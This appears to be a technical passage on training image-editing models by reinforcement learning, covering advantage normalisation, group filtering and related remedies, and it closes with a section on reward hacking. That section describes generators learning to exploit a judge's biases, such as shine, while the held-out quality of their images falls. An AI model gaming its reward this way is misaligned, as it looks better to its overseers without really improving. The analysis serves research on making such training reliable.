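The noise may be smaller for easy edits, because small changes in the logits hardly move the expected rating when nearly all the probability is on "5". If "5" has 97% and "4" has 3%, raising the logit of "5" by 0.1 adds about 0.0006 to the rescaled score, compared with 0.005 for image A earlier. But dividing by the group's own deviation cancels this reduction, because the smaller the differences within a group, the more the division enlarges them.

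Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies a consistent bias in the same way. Suppose again that six of 12 equally good red cars are shinier, but the judge adds only 0.01 for the shine. The shiny cars get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the shiny ones had succeeded and the others had failed. If quality varied within the group with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same bonus would change an advantage by only about 0.05.

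### From scores to weights in DiffusionNFT

Edit-R1 trains with DiffusionNFT, which turns each score into a weight $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a positive number that sets the scale, and "clip" replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. An edit gets 0.5 if its score equals the group's mean, 1 if its score is at least $Z$ above the mean, and 0 if it is at least $Z$ below.

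Zheng and colleagues interpret $r$ as the probability that an image belongs to a set of good images rather than a set of bad ones. "Good" is relative to the group, so an edit that scores 0.96 gets an $r$ below 0.5 if the others in its group scored higher.

The program then blends each finished edit $x_0$ with fresh noise $x_1$, as in ordinary flow matching, and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\lVert v^{+} - v \rVert^2 + (1 - r)\,\lVert v^{-} - v \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

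The symbols have these meanings:

- $v = x_1 - x_0$ is the true velocity for this edit and this noise.
- $v^{\text{old}}$ is the velocity predicted by the copy of the editor that made the edit.
- $v_\theta$ is the velocity predicted by the editor in training, whose weights are $\theta$.
- $v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v^{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta$ and $v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v^{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$ are two mixtures of these predictions, with a positive constant $\beta$.
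- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over instructions, edits, noise and blending proportions.

The published settings for Edit-R1 imply $\beta = 1$, which makes $v^{+}$ equal to $v_\theta$ and $v^{-}$ its mirror image on the other side of $v^{\text{old}}$. When $r = 1$, only the first term counts, and training moves $v_\theta$ towards the velocity that leads to this edit. When $r = 0$, only the second term counts, and training moves the mirror image towards that velocity, which moves $v_\theta$ away from it.

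For weights in between, it helps to write $d = v_\theta - v^{\text{old}}$ for the change in the prediction and $e = v - v^{\text{old}}$ for the old prediction's distance from the true velocity. The expression inside the average becomes

$$\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 - 2\beta\,(2r - 1)\, d \cdot e + \lVert e \rVert^2$$

and for a single image it is smallest at

$$d = \frac{2r - 1}{\beta}\, e$$

The factor $2r - 1$ is the clipped fraction from the formula for $r$, so it acts as an advantage limited to between −1 and 1. When $r = 0.5$, the factor is zero and the best option is no change. In practice, training averages over many images, so no single edit determines the prediction, but $2r - 1$ gives the strength and direction of each edit's influence.

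The result for the red cars now depends on $Z$. The program can set $Z$ to the group's own deviation (local) or to the deviation of all groups' scores pooled together (global), assumed here to be 0.2.

| $Z$ | $r$ for the red cars | $r$ for the removals |
|---|---|---|
| Local: 0.007 and 0.212 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Global: 0.2 for both | 0.475, 0.5, 0.5, 0.525 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

When scores are normalised by the local deviation, a successful edit that scores 0.96 counts as a complete failure. Using the global deviation instead reduces the influence of the best and worst red cars from 1 to 0.05 and leaves that of the best and worst removals at 1.

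Clipping also limits outliers. In GRPO, if 11 of 12 edits get the same score and one differs, the advantage of that one is $\pm\sqrt{11}$, or about ±3.3. DiffusionNFT clips it to ±1.

### Which deviation Edit-R1 used

*UniWorld-V2* describes $Z$ as a normalising factor "such as the global std of the rewards", and Zheng and colleagues also mention the global deviation only as a possible choice. But Li and colleagues justify their filter by arguing that division exaggerates meaningless differences in groups with high, nearly equal scores, which is true when the divisor is the local deviation. With a global deviation of 0.2, the red cars would influence training at a twentieth of full strength even without a filter, so the filter would have much less noise to remove.

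The published settings don't include $Z$. In an experiment with FLUX.1 Kontext, Li and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO and with "its variant using local std". This wording suggests that they regarded the global standard deviation as the normal choice for Flow-GRPO, but it doesn't show what they used in DiffusionNFT.

The filter could still be useful with a global deviation if that deviation became small, which may happen as an editor improves and more of its scores approach 1. Suppose every group had a deviation of 0.007, like the red cars, and the group means had a deviation of only 0.02. The global deviation would then be about 0.021, and the best red car would get an $r$ of 0.74 instead of 0.525.

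### Pref-GRPO and the illusory advantage

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed failures they saw in text-to-image training to group normalisation. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using Flow-GRPO and reward models that score one image at a time. The rewards kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. The scores within a group lay close together, so normalisation inflated the advantages, which they call "illusory".

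Their analysis takes the deviation out of the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. Leaving out the method's clipping and its penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gradient for one group is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (s_i - \bar{s})\, \nabla \rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the new policy's probability for image $i$ divided by the old policy's. The factor $1/\sigma$ is 141 for the red cars and 4.7 for the removals.

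The differences in the sum shrink along with $\sigma$, so Wang and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that the gradient grows as $\sigma$ shrinks and that groups with close scores cause excessive updates. The update for the red cars is about as large as the update for the removals, although the red cars' scores contain far less information.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. The reward for image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

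$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\{\text{image } i \text{ beats image } j\}$$

The program then puts the win rates into the usual advantage formula, including the division by the group's deviation.

Win rates can't bunch together the way scores do. If eight images are ranked consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, with a standard deviation of 0.33, however little the images differ. But the amplification now happens in the comparisons, because two nearly identical images still produce a winner and a loser. If every comparison were a coin flip, the standard deviation of the win rates would typically be about 0.19, and dividing by it would again turn pure noise into full-sized advantages.

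The method could still help if judges order close images more reliably when the images are presented together, as Wang and colleagues argue. They trained with groups of eight and tested how well the images matched their prompts on three benchmarks: T2I-CompBench, GenEval and their own UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The comparison method scored highest on all three, and the table shows the results on GenEval and UniGenBench. HPSv2 and UnifiedReward are reward models that score single images.

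| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Comparisons by UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the judge. Converting to win rates keeps the judge the same, so it isolates the effect of the new reward. This added 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval. Switching to a judge that compares images directly added another 5.14 and 2.40 points, respectively.

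Wang and colleagues nevertheless call relative comparison the key stabilising factor, mainly because the conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. They support this with sample images, which are weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

They also tested how well the method copes with errors by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10%. The scores fell only slightly, to 67.92 and 70.12. But these reversals were random, so many of them cancel out. The test does not cover errors that all go in the same direction, such as those of a judge that always picks the shinier car.

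### Super-linear advantage shaping

In May 2026, a formula for the distortion appeared in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026). They divide the range of possible rewards into $n$ intervals and find that, for large groups, the expected value of the normalised advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] = \frac{G-1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_j + \epsilon}\; p_j\,(r_j - \eta_j)$$

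Here, $p_j$ is the true probability of interval $j$, $r_j$ is the image's reward in that interval (not the weight $r$ in DiffusionNFT), and $\eta_j$ is the policy's average reward. $\sigma_j$ is the expected deviation within a group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The true advantage is the sum of $p_j(r_j - \eta_j)$ alone. The factor $(G-1)/G$ appears because the group's mean includes the image's own score. It is harmless because it is the same for every group (0.92 for groups of 12). The factor $1/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)$ biases the estimate because it differs between groups and is largest where the scores are closest together.

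This bias would exist even with a perfect judge. An improvement from 0.97 to 0.98 in recolouring cars would count as much as one from 0.5 to 0.8 in removing them. Training with the local deviation therefore gives extra weight to instructions that the editor nearly always carries out well or nearly always fails to carry out, instead of maximising the average score.

The simplest correction is to leave out the division:

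$$A_i = s_i - \bar{s}$$

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for language models, makes the same change. Sun and colleagues show that, with this advantage, the best small step changes each output's probability in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. A difference 30 times as large therefore has 30 times the effect.

They consider this still too much weight for small differences, which they expect to be mostly noise. Their method raises the differences to a power:

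$$\tilde{A}_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta_i = s_i - \bar{s}$$

If $\gamma$ were 1, the best red car would get 0.0001 and the best removal 0.09, a ratio of 900. The program then divides by the deviation over the whole batch to keep the update size steady.

Sun and colleagues derive the power from a modified measure of the distance between two policies, which penalises large changes less where the advantage is large. They chose this measure to favour large advantages, and they chose a power for simplicity, so the derivation is not independent evidence that small differences are noise.

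The experiments used rewards from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, and from a later version of HPSv2. The baseline was DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
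| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

With FLUX.1-dev, the new method avoided most of the damage that DanceGRPO did, but it barely improved on the untrained model. On long prompts it made the model slightly worse, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a shortage of long prompts in the training data. The comparison also changes both the power and the deviation, so replacing the local deviation with that of the whole batch might have achieved much of the gain without the power.

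### What each remedy gives up

The table below shows the weight that each method gives to the best image in each of the two example groups. The weights for win rates are for the case where the comparison model ranks one of the two middle images above the other.

| Method | Best red car (0.98) | Best removal (0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local deviation | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Win rates with local deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1 |
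| Global deviation of 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.5, or 1 after clipping | 30, or 20 |
| No division | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Super-linear with $\gamma = 1$, before the batch division | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 900 |

Before clipping, dividing by a global deviation gives the same ratio as not dividing, because the results differ only by a constant factor. In GRPO, this factor acts much like a change in the learning rate. DiffusionNFT is more sensitive to it. Without division ($Z = 1$), the best removal gets an $r$ of 0.65 instead of 1, so its effect on the update is less than a third as strong.

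Without the division, the size of the updates also depends on the scale of the score. Using ratings from 0–5 instead of rescaling them to 0–1 would make every advantage five times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch corrects for this, but it makes the weight of one instruction depend on the others in the batch. A few groups with widely spread scores can raise this deviation and weaken the signal from the rest.

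Both methods suppress small differences, even real ones. Suppose an editor is very bad at changing the letters on a sign, and its attempts score 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08. The best one may be the first to get a letter right. Its advantage is 1.41 with the local deviation but only 0.15 with a global deviation of 0.2, so the editor may learn its hardest tasks slowly. Edit-R1's filter would keep this group, because it only removes groups with a high mean. Super-linear shaping makes the problem worse. With $\gamma = 1$, the best sign edit has a hundredth of the weight of the best removal, compared with a tenth without division.

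Super-linear shaping also gives extreme scores more influence. In the first example of group comparison, the four attempts at a red car scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. The last score is 0.5 below the mean and the two middle scores are 0.1 above it, so with $\gamma = 1$ the last attempt has 25 times the weight of a middle one instead of five times. If the judge misread that picture, its mistake dominates the group.

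Win rates have the opposite weakness, because they discard the size of the differences. In the same group, the win rates would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The two cars that each have one unpainted door are equally good, but the update would encourage one and discourage the other.

Comparing outputs in pairs also takes longer than scoring each one separately. In timings by Wang and colleagues, computing the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. A group of 12 edits has 66 pairs, so a training round in Edit-R1 would need 1,584 comparisons instead of 288 scores.

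A compromise would be to keep the local deviation but add a much larger constant to it. With 0.05 added, the best red car gets 0.18, the best sign 0.42 and the best removal 1.14. This reduces the noise among the red cars but keeps a usable signal for the sign.

The right constant depends on how noisy the judge is, which developers can't determine from the spread of one group's scores. A spread of 0.02 may reflect real progress in editing a sign or only noise among edits of a red car. Developers could estimate the noise with the earlier test that compares two versions of the prompt. If rewording the prompt typically shifts the score differences between edits by 0.02, a gap of 0.02 in a single set of scores is weak evidence that one edit is better.

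## Filtering out low-variance groups

Edit-R1 filters groups like the red cars out of the update before normalisation. The filter uses only the mean and spread of a group's scores.

### The rule and its two conditions

In each round, the program goes through the 24 groups of 12 edits as follows:

1. Take the judge's 12 scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Compute their mean and their spread.
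3. If the mean is above 0.9 and the spread is below 0.05, leave the group out of the update.
4. Otherwise, normalise the scores and train on the group.

A mean of 0.9 corresponds to an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, and a spread of 0.05 to a quarter of a rating point. If the spread is a standard deviation, the rule treats the examples from the previous section, and one new group, like this:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
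|---|---|---|---|
| Red cars, all good | 0.97 | 0.007 | Dropped |
| Eleven good red cars at 0.97, one failure at 0.2 | 0.906 | 0.213 | Kept |
| Removals, from poor to good | 0.5 | 0.212 | Kept |
| Letters on a sign, all bad | 0.05 | 0.021 | Kept |

Either condition alone would remove useful groups. Filtering only on the mean would drop the group with one failed car, although the failure is easy to tell from the successes. Filtering only on the spread would drop the sign edits, one of which may be the first to get a letter right.

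However, the rule also keeps groups of bad edits whose scores differ only by noise, which normalisation then amplifies. Suppose the car stays blue in all 12 attempts, and the scores vary between 0.02 and 0.1 depending on how sharp the street looks. The filter keeps this group, and the update favours sharpness, which has nothing to do with the instruction. Li and colleagues justify the filter by pointing to easy instructions, but give no reason to think that low scores are less noisy than high ones. A better argument for treating low and high scores differently is that a small real improvement matters more when the editor is failing than when it has almost succeeded.

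The filter also lets large errors through, so it protects only against small errors that normalisation would enlarge. Suppose six of 12 equally good cars are shinier than the rest. If the judge adds 0.01 to their scores for the shine, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the filter drops the group as long as the mean is above 0.9. If the judge adds 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.075 and the filter keeps the group.

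In DiffusionNFT, leaving a group out differs slightly from giving every edit in it the neutral weight of 0.5. With that weight, the part of the loss that depends on the editor's change $d$ is

$$\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$$

which holds the editor's predictions for this instruction close to those of the older copy. Dropping the group removes this restraint too. The editor then has slightly more freedom to change how it recolours cars while it learns to remove them.

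### Standard deviation or variance

*UniWorld-V2* describes the second threshold, 0.05, as a standard deviation in one place and as a variance in another. The two readings give very different filters. The group with eleven cars at 0.97 and one at 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.213 and a variance of 0.045, so the filter keeps it if the threshold applies to the standard deviation and drops it if the threshold applies to the variance.

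When eleven edits score the same and the twelfth scores lower by $\delta$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{11}{12}\,\delta^2 \approx 0.076\,\delta^2$$

The standard deviation reaches 0.05 when $\delta$ is 0.18, or about 0.9 points on the 0-to-5 scale. The variance reaches 0.05 only when $\delta$ is 0.81, or about 4 points. If the threshold applies to the variance, the filter would usually remove a group of successes with one obvious failure.

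The variance reading would also make the second condition almost redundant. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$. This limit is 0.09 for a mean of 0.9 and falls below 0.05 once the mean exceeds about 0.947. Above that mean, the filter would drop every group regardless of its spread.

The standard deviation is therefore the more plausible reading. The threshold's symbol in the published settings, $\tau_\sigma$, also suggests this. The paper alone doesn't settle the definition, so anyone who reproduces the method should take it from the code that Li and colleagues have released.

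### How much of the spread is signal

If real differences in quality and scoring noise are independent, the variance of a group's scores is the sum of the two variances:

$$\sigma^2 = \tau^2 + \nu^2$$

As before, $\tau$ belongs to quality and $\nu$ to noise. The program can observe only $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores. With an estimate of $\nu$, it can work out what share of the variance is signal:

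$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 - \frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, then in a group with an observed standard deviation of 0.035, the share of variance not due to noise is 1 − 0.0009/0.001225, or about 27%. In a group with an observed standard deviation of 0.15, it is 96%.

The square root of this share is the correlation between score and quality within the group. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the correlation also gives the chance that the scores put two randomly chosen edits in the right order:

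| Observed deviation | Signal share | Correlation with quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 27% | 0.52 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.15 | 96% | 0.98 | 94% |

At this noise level, a threshold of 0.05 removes some groups whose scores are still fairly informative. In a group at 0.035, for example, the scores still order two thirds of the pairs correctly. Local normalisation does harm here because it gives this group the same weight as one whose scores order 94% of the pairs correctly.

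Twelve scores also give only a rough estimate of the deviation. If many groups had a true deviation of 0.05, about 95% of them would have a measured deviation between 0.03 and 0.07. Whether a group passes the filter therefore depends partly on how large its noise happened to be.

### One threshold for all tasks

Edit-R1 uses the same threshold for every type of edit, although the judge may be much more reliable on some than on others. Suppose that its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for recolouring and 0.06 for changing letters, and that both of these groups have a mean above 0.9:

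| Task | Noise deviation | Observed deviation | Signal share | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 0.01 | 0.04 | 94% | Drops the group |
| Changing letters | 0.06 | 0.065 | 15% | Keeps the group |

The filter is wrong in both cases. In the noisier task, even a group of 12 equally good edits would exceed the threshold about 70% of the time. No single threshold works for both tasks. To ensure that at least half the variance is signal, the threshold has to be $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.014 for recolouring and 0.085 for letters.

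To set a limit for each task, developers could use the earlier test with two wordings of the prompt. For each edit, they would subtract the group's mean from both scores and take the difference between the results. If the two wordings produce independent noise of the same size, these differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$, so a value of 0.042 implies noise of about 0.03. The estimate will be too low if the wordings share some errors. For example, if the judge gives shiny cars higher scores under both prompts, the test would count that bias as a real difference in quality.

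The limit also has to match the reward model. Sun and colleagues give CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 as an example of a group with clear differences. These scores have a standard deviation of only 0.011, so they would count as nearly equal under Edit-R1's limit of 0.05. A limit copied from one reward to another can therefore be meaningless, even if both rewards range from 0 to 1.

### The component test on GEdit-Bench

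Li and colleagues tested the filter by adding the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen-Image-Edit [2509] and measuring the results on GEdit-Bench:

| Version | Score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.54 | – |
| DiffusionNFT with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 7.66 | 0.12 |
| With a 32-billion-parameter judge instead | 7.74 | 0.08 |
| With group filtering added | 7.76 | 0.02 |

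The filter accounts for about an eleventh of the total gain, and the larger judge accounts for four times as much as the filter. The table gives a score of 7.74 before filtering, but the paper's text gives 7.72, which would double the filter's contribution from 0.02 to 0.04.

Neither figure is good evidence that filtering helps. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the score would change if they retrained the same version with different random noise. The benchmark also adds uncertainty. If it contained 600 edits, and the difference between two editors' scores on the same instruction had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gain would be 0.06. Measuring a gain of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 22,500 edits.

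The test also covers only one combination of editor and judge. The filter might help more with the 7-billion-parameter judge if that judge's scores are noisier, but the table includes filter results only for the larger judge. A weaker editor would produce fewer groups with a mean above 0.9, so the filter would probably remove fewer groups.

Li and colleagues introduce the filter partly to make training more stable, but a final benchmark score is a poor measure of stability. A better test would compare how much runs vary and how many collapse, using several runs with the filter and several without. It would also include runs that drop the same number of groups at random. If those did equally well, the benefit would not come from removing noisy groups. The test should also report how many groups the filter removes, since a filter that removes few groups can't have much effect.

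### DAPO's dynamic sampling

DAPO, a 2025 system for training language models by reinforcement learning, also leaves groups out, but for a different reason. Its dynamic sampling discards any group whose rewards are all identical and samples new groups until the batch is full.

*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov et al., 2026) used this procedure to train a small network that assists a diffusion language model, which starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time. The network has about 0.3 million parameters and chooses which blanks to fill and which words to erase and predict again. The model produces eight answers to each mathematics or programming question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The procedure accepts a group of eight only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. It continues until it has 16 accepted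 groups, and stops without updating the network if 1,024 attempts don't produce that many.

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the group doesn't affect the direction of the update, and replacing it makes better use of the batch. Edit-R1's filter removes groups whose advantages are nonzero but would mostly reflect noise, and it does not replace them.

DAPO's rule would remove almost no groups scored with logits, because logit scores are hardly ever identical. The rule also drops a group of eight answers whether all are right or all are wrong. This makes sense with rewards of 0 and 1, which can't show that one wrong answer is closer than another. Logit scores can, at least in principle, distinguish between bad edits in this way, which is another reason to keep groups of bad edits in Edit-R1.

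Replacing rejected groups can take a lot of compute. To collect 32,768 accepted groups for each network, Shibaev and colleagues had to sample many more. In the table, the number of calls is how many times the language model runs for one answer.

| Task | Calls per answer | Groups sampled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 74,845 | 43.8% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 60,539 | 54.1% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 75,748 | 43.3% |
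| Programming | 8 | 99,632 | 32.9% |
| Programming | 32 | 81,877 | 40.0% |

The programming run with eight calls discarded 66,864 groups, or about 535,000 answers. It sampled 65% more groups than the mathematics run with eight calls, but both count as the same amount of training. Shibaev and colleagues note this limitation of measuring training by accepted groups.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that eight answers include both successes and failures is

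$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for a probability of 0.5, 57% for 0.9, and 8% for either 0.99 or 0.01. The low values at both extremes may explain why mathematics groups were least likely to pass with 4 and with 64 calls, since the model often fails every time with few calls and often succeeds every time with many.

The low acceptance rates also suggest that the model nearly always solved some questions and nearly always failed others. After training with eight calls, it solved 53.6% of the test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 19.0% of those from the harder MATH500. If the questions within each collection were equally difficult for it, around 90% of groups would have mixed results, but only 54% did.

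Shibaev and colleagues do not report a version that omits the resampling, so their results show its cost but not its benefit.

### Learning from groups with equal rewards

A group of equal rewards looks uninformative because GRPO compares each output only with the others in its group. Eight correct answers are still evidence that the model is doing something right. A program could use this evidence by comparing each score with a reference value $B$ from outside the group, such as the average over recent rounds:

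$$A_i = s_i - B$$

If $B$ is 0.6, each of 12 red cars that score 0.97 gets an advantage of 0.37. Training would then reinforce all of them, which could help the editor retain a skill it has already learned. A group of 12 failures would get negative advantages, even though none is better than the others.

The drawback is that the judge's shared errors no longer cancel. If the judge overrated every edit of a particular photograph, the update would wrongly reinforce those edits. Exact correctness checks in mathematics don't have this problem, so an outside reference is safer there than with a multimodal judge.

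### Reducing the weight instead of dropping the group

Sun and colleagues derive three possible remedies from their analysis of normalisation: filtering out prompts with little variance in their rewards, using a more discriminating reward model, and changing how the algorithm scales the advantages. They chose the third, so their super-linear method keeps every group and gives small differences less weight.

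The signal share suggests another way to set the weight. A program could multiply the normalised advantages of a group by

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For groups with a mean above 0.9 and noise of 0.03, this compares with Edit-R1's filter as follows:

| Observed deviation | Edit-R1's filter | Weight by signal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.035 | 0 | 0.27 |
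| 0.049 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.051 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.96 |

The filter can drop a group with a deviation of 0.049 and keep one with 0.051, although they are about equally informative. Gradual weighting avoids this jump. It also needs no condition on the mean, so it reduces the influence of bad edits whose scores differ only by noise. This may be a disadvantage for the sign edits, because a real first success could look like noise.

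If developers know the noise level, the best possible weighting can't do worse than the best filter, because it can also assign a weight of zero. In practice they have to estimate the noise, and a poor estimate could do more damage than a crude threshold. If they estimate the noise at 0.01 when it is really 0.06, the weight for an observed deviation of 0.065 would be 0.98 instead of 0.15. Li and colleagues did not compare their filter with any gradual weighting.

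### Outliers within a group

A filter that keeps or drops whole groups doesn't correct a single unreliable score in a group it keeps. For each prompt, *GAPO* (2025), a method for training language models to edit code, looks for an outlier-free interval where the rewards are densest. It then compares each score with the median of that interval instead of the group's mean.

Applied to the eleven good cars and one failure, this would change the reference value from 0.906 to 0.97. If the program still divides by the group's standard deviation, the results are:

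| | Advantage with the group mean | Advantage with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eleven good cars | +0.30 | 0 |
| The failed car | −3.32 | −3.62 |

With the mean, a single failure makes the update reinforce all eleven successes, including any flaws they share. With the median, the successes have no effect on the update. But the failed car has even more influence than before, so using the median doesn't correct the error if the judge scored that car wrongly. DiffusionNFT would limit this influence by clipping both negative values to −1.

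*GAPO* reports more exact matches than GRPO and DAPO with nine language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data came from 51,844 real editing tasks in ten programming languages. Whether the same change would help with images depends on whether outliers in a judge's scores are usually noise or reflect real failures, because a low score that reflects a real failure should keep its influence.

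### Wasted images, smaller batches and harder inputs

Edit-R1 filters groups after generating and scoring their images, so filtering doesn't reduce the work of either step. If it drops 6 of 24 groups, with 12 images in each, the update uses 216 of the 288 scored images and the other 72 are discarded.

A smaller batch usually means a noisier update, but not if the dropped groups contained only noise. Suppose that each of the other 18 groups contributes one unit of signal, and that all 24 have noise of the same size after normalisation. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole update is then

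$$\frac{18}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 3.7 \text{ without the filter}, \qquad \frac{18}{\sqrt{18}} \approx 4.2 \text{ with it}$$

Generating a third more images without a filter would give the same 15% gain. Replacing the six dropped groups would raise the ratio to 4.9, but the program would have to generate about 32 groups to find 24 that pass. The calculation favours the filter because it assumes that the dropped groups contain no signal and that every group gets the same weight. With a global deviation, the dropped groups would have had little influence, so removing them would gain much less.

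A program could avoid some of the wasted work by making four edits first and generating the other eight only if the first four don't all score high. This would miss some groups in which a later edit fails. After dropping an instruction several times, the program could also skip it for a few rounds before testing it again.

Filtering also changes the mix of instructions the editor trains on. The groups Edit-R1 drops have high scores, so the remaining ones come more often from difficult instructions. Shibaev and colleagues likewise note that filtering makes the training distribution depend on what the policy can currently do. The groups discarded in their case would have had zero advantages anyway, whereas those Edit-R1 discards would have influenced the update.

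Some of this shift is desirable, because the editor has little left to learn from recolouring cars. It is also partly self-correcting, because if the editor gets worse at recolouring, its scores fall or spread out and the instruction returns to the update. But this works only for mistakes that change the judge's scores. If the judge gives 0.95 to every edit that changes a sign, whether or not the new letters are right, the filter will keep removing these groups and the editor will not train on them. When the filter starts to remove many more groups, developers should look at the images, since falling variance can also be a sign of reward hacking.

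Difficult instructions may also be harder to judge. To score the removal of the car, the judge has to compare the new street with its surroundings, while to score a recolouring it mainly has to check the car. If the judge makes larger errors on removals, a filter that drops easy groups can raise the average noise in the rest of the batch. Replacing the dropped groups strengthens this effect because the new groups must also pass the filter.

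The size of the training set also matters for replacement. In one experiment, Shibaev and colleagues trained on only eight questions, so their program had to reuse questions, with new random noise each time, to fill a batch of 16 groups. In Edit-R1, the editor would train on the same pictures more often if replacements came mainly from the two clothing tasks, which have only 600 samples each.

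## How training exploits the judge

Averaging, careful normalisation and filtering reduce the influence of small or random errors in the scores. They do little about an error that the judge repeats whenever a certain feature appears, because the model being trained can learn to produce that feature more often. When this raises the reward without the intended improvement, researchers call it reward hacking.

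### Why a well-tested judge can fail

Suppose a judge slightly overrates shiny cars. In an editor's early attempts at "change the car to red", quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge's bias toward shine adds independent variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation between score and quality is 0.995, so a comparison with human raters would hardly reveal the bias. After some training, almost every car is red, and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.005. If the variation from shine is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.24. Most of the difference between two scores now comes from shine, even though the judge is the same.

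Training also produces images unlike any the judge was tested on. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high reward usually goes with good quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. For example, a judge with fixed weights may keep rewarding shine after the cars look like mirrors, when a person would stop.

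Random errors, by contrast, partly cancel out because they change direction from round to round. Suppose that in each round the bias pushes the editor towards shine by 0.01, while noise pushes it by about 0.1 in a random direction. After 100 rounds, each has moved the editor by about 1. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has moved it by about 10 and the bias by 100.

An experiment with two narrow rewards suggests that little of the damage comes from noise. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce either the requested lettering or the requested objects. The lettering reward rose from 0.58 to 0.93 and the object reward from 0.63 to 0.95. But the images' score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11 with the lettering reward and to 6.73 with the object reward. Without GRPO's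 division by the group's standard deviation, which inflates small differences, the score still fell to 8.32 and 6.91 respectively. Leaving out the division therefore prevented only about 13% and 6% of the losses.

He and colleagues call a reward hackable only if maximising it can make the policy worse, by the true standard, than it was before training. Under this strict definition, an editor that makes its cars shinier has hacked the reward only if people like its results less than the original editor's.

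### Drift from the source image

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit for the same number of steps with judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. With the smallest judge, the edited pictures drifted from the originals. For example, an editor with this fault might respond to "change the car to red" by producing an attractive red car but also altering the street around it.

The prompt may have contributed. Its definition of a score of 5 does not mention the rest of the picture, so protecting the street depends on whether the task-specific requirements cover it and whether the judge checks them. Luo and colleagues found that even a judge with 72 billion parameters did worse than chance at this check.

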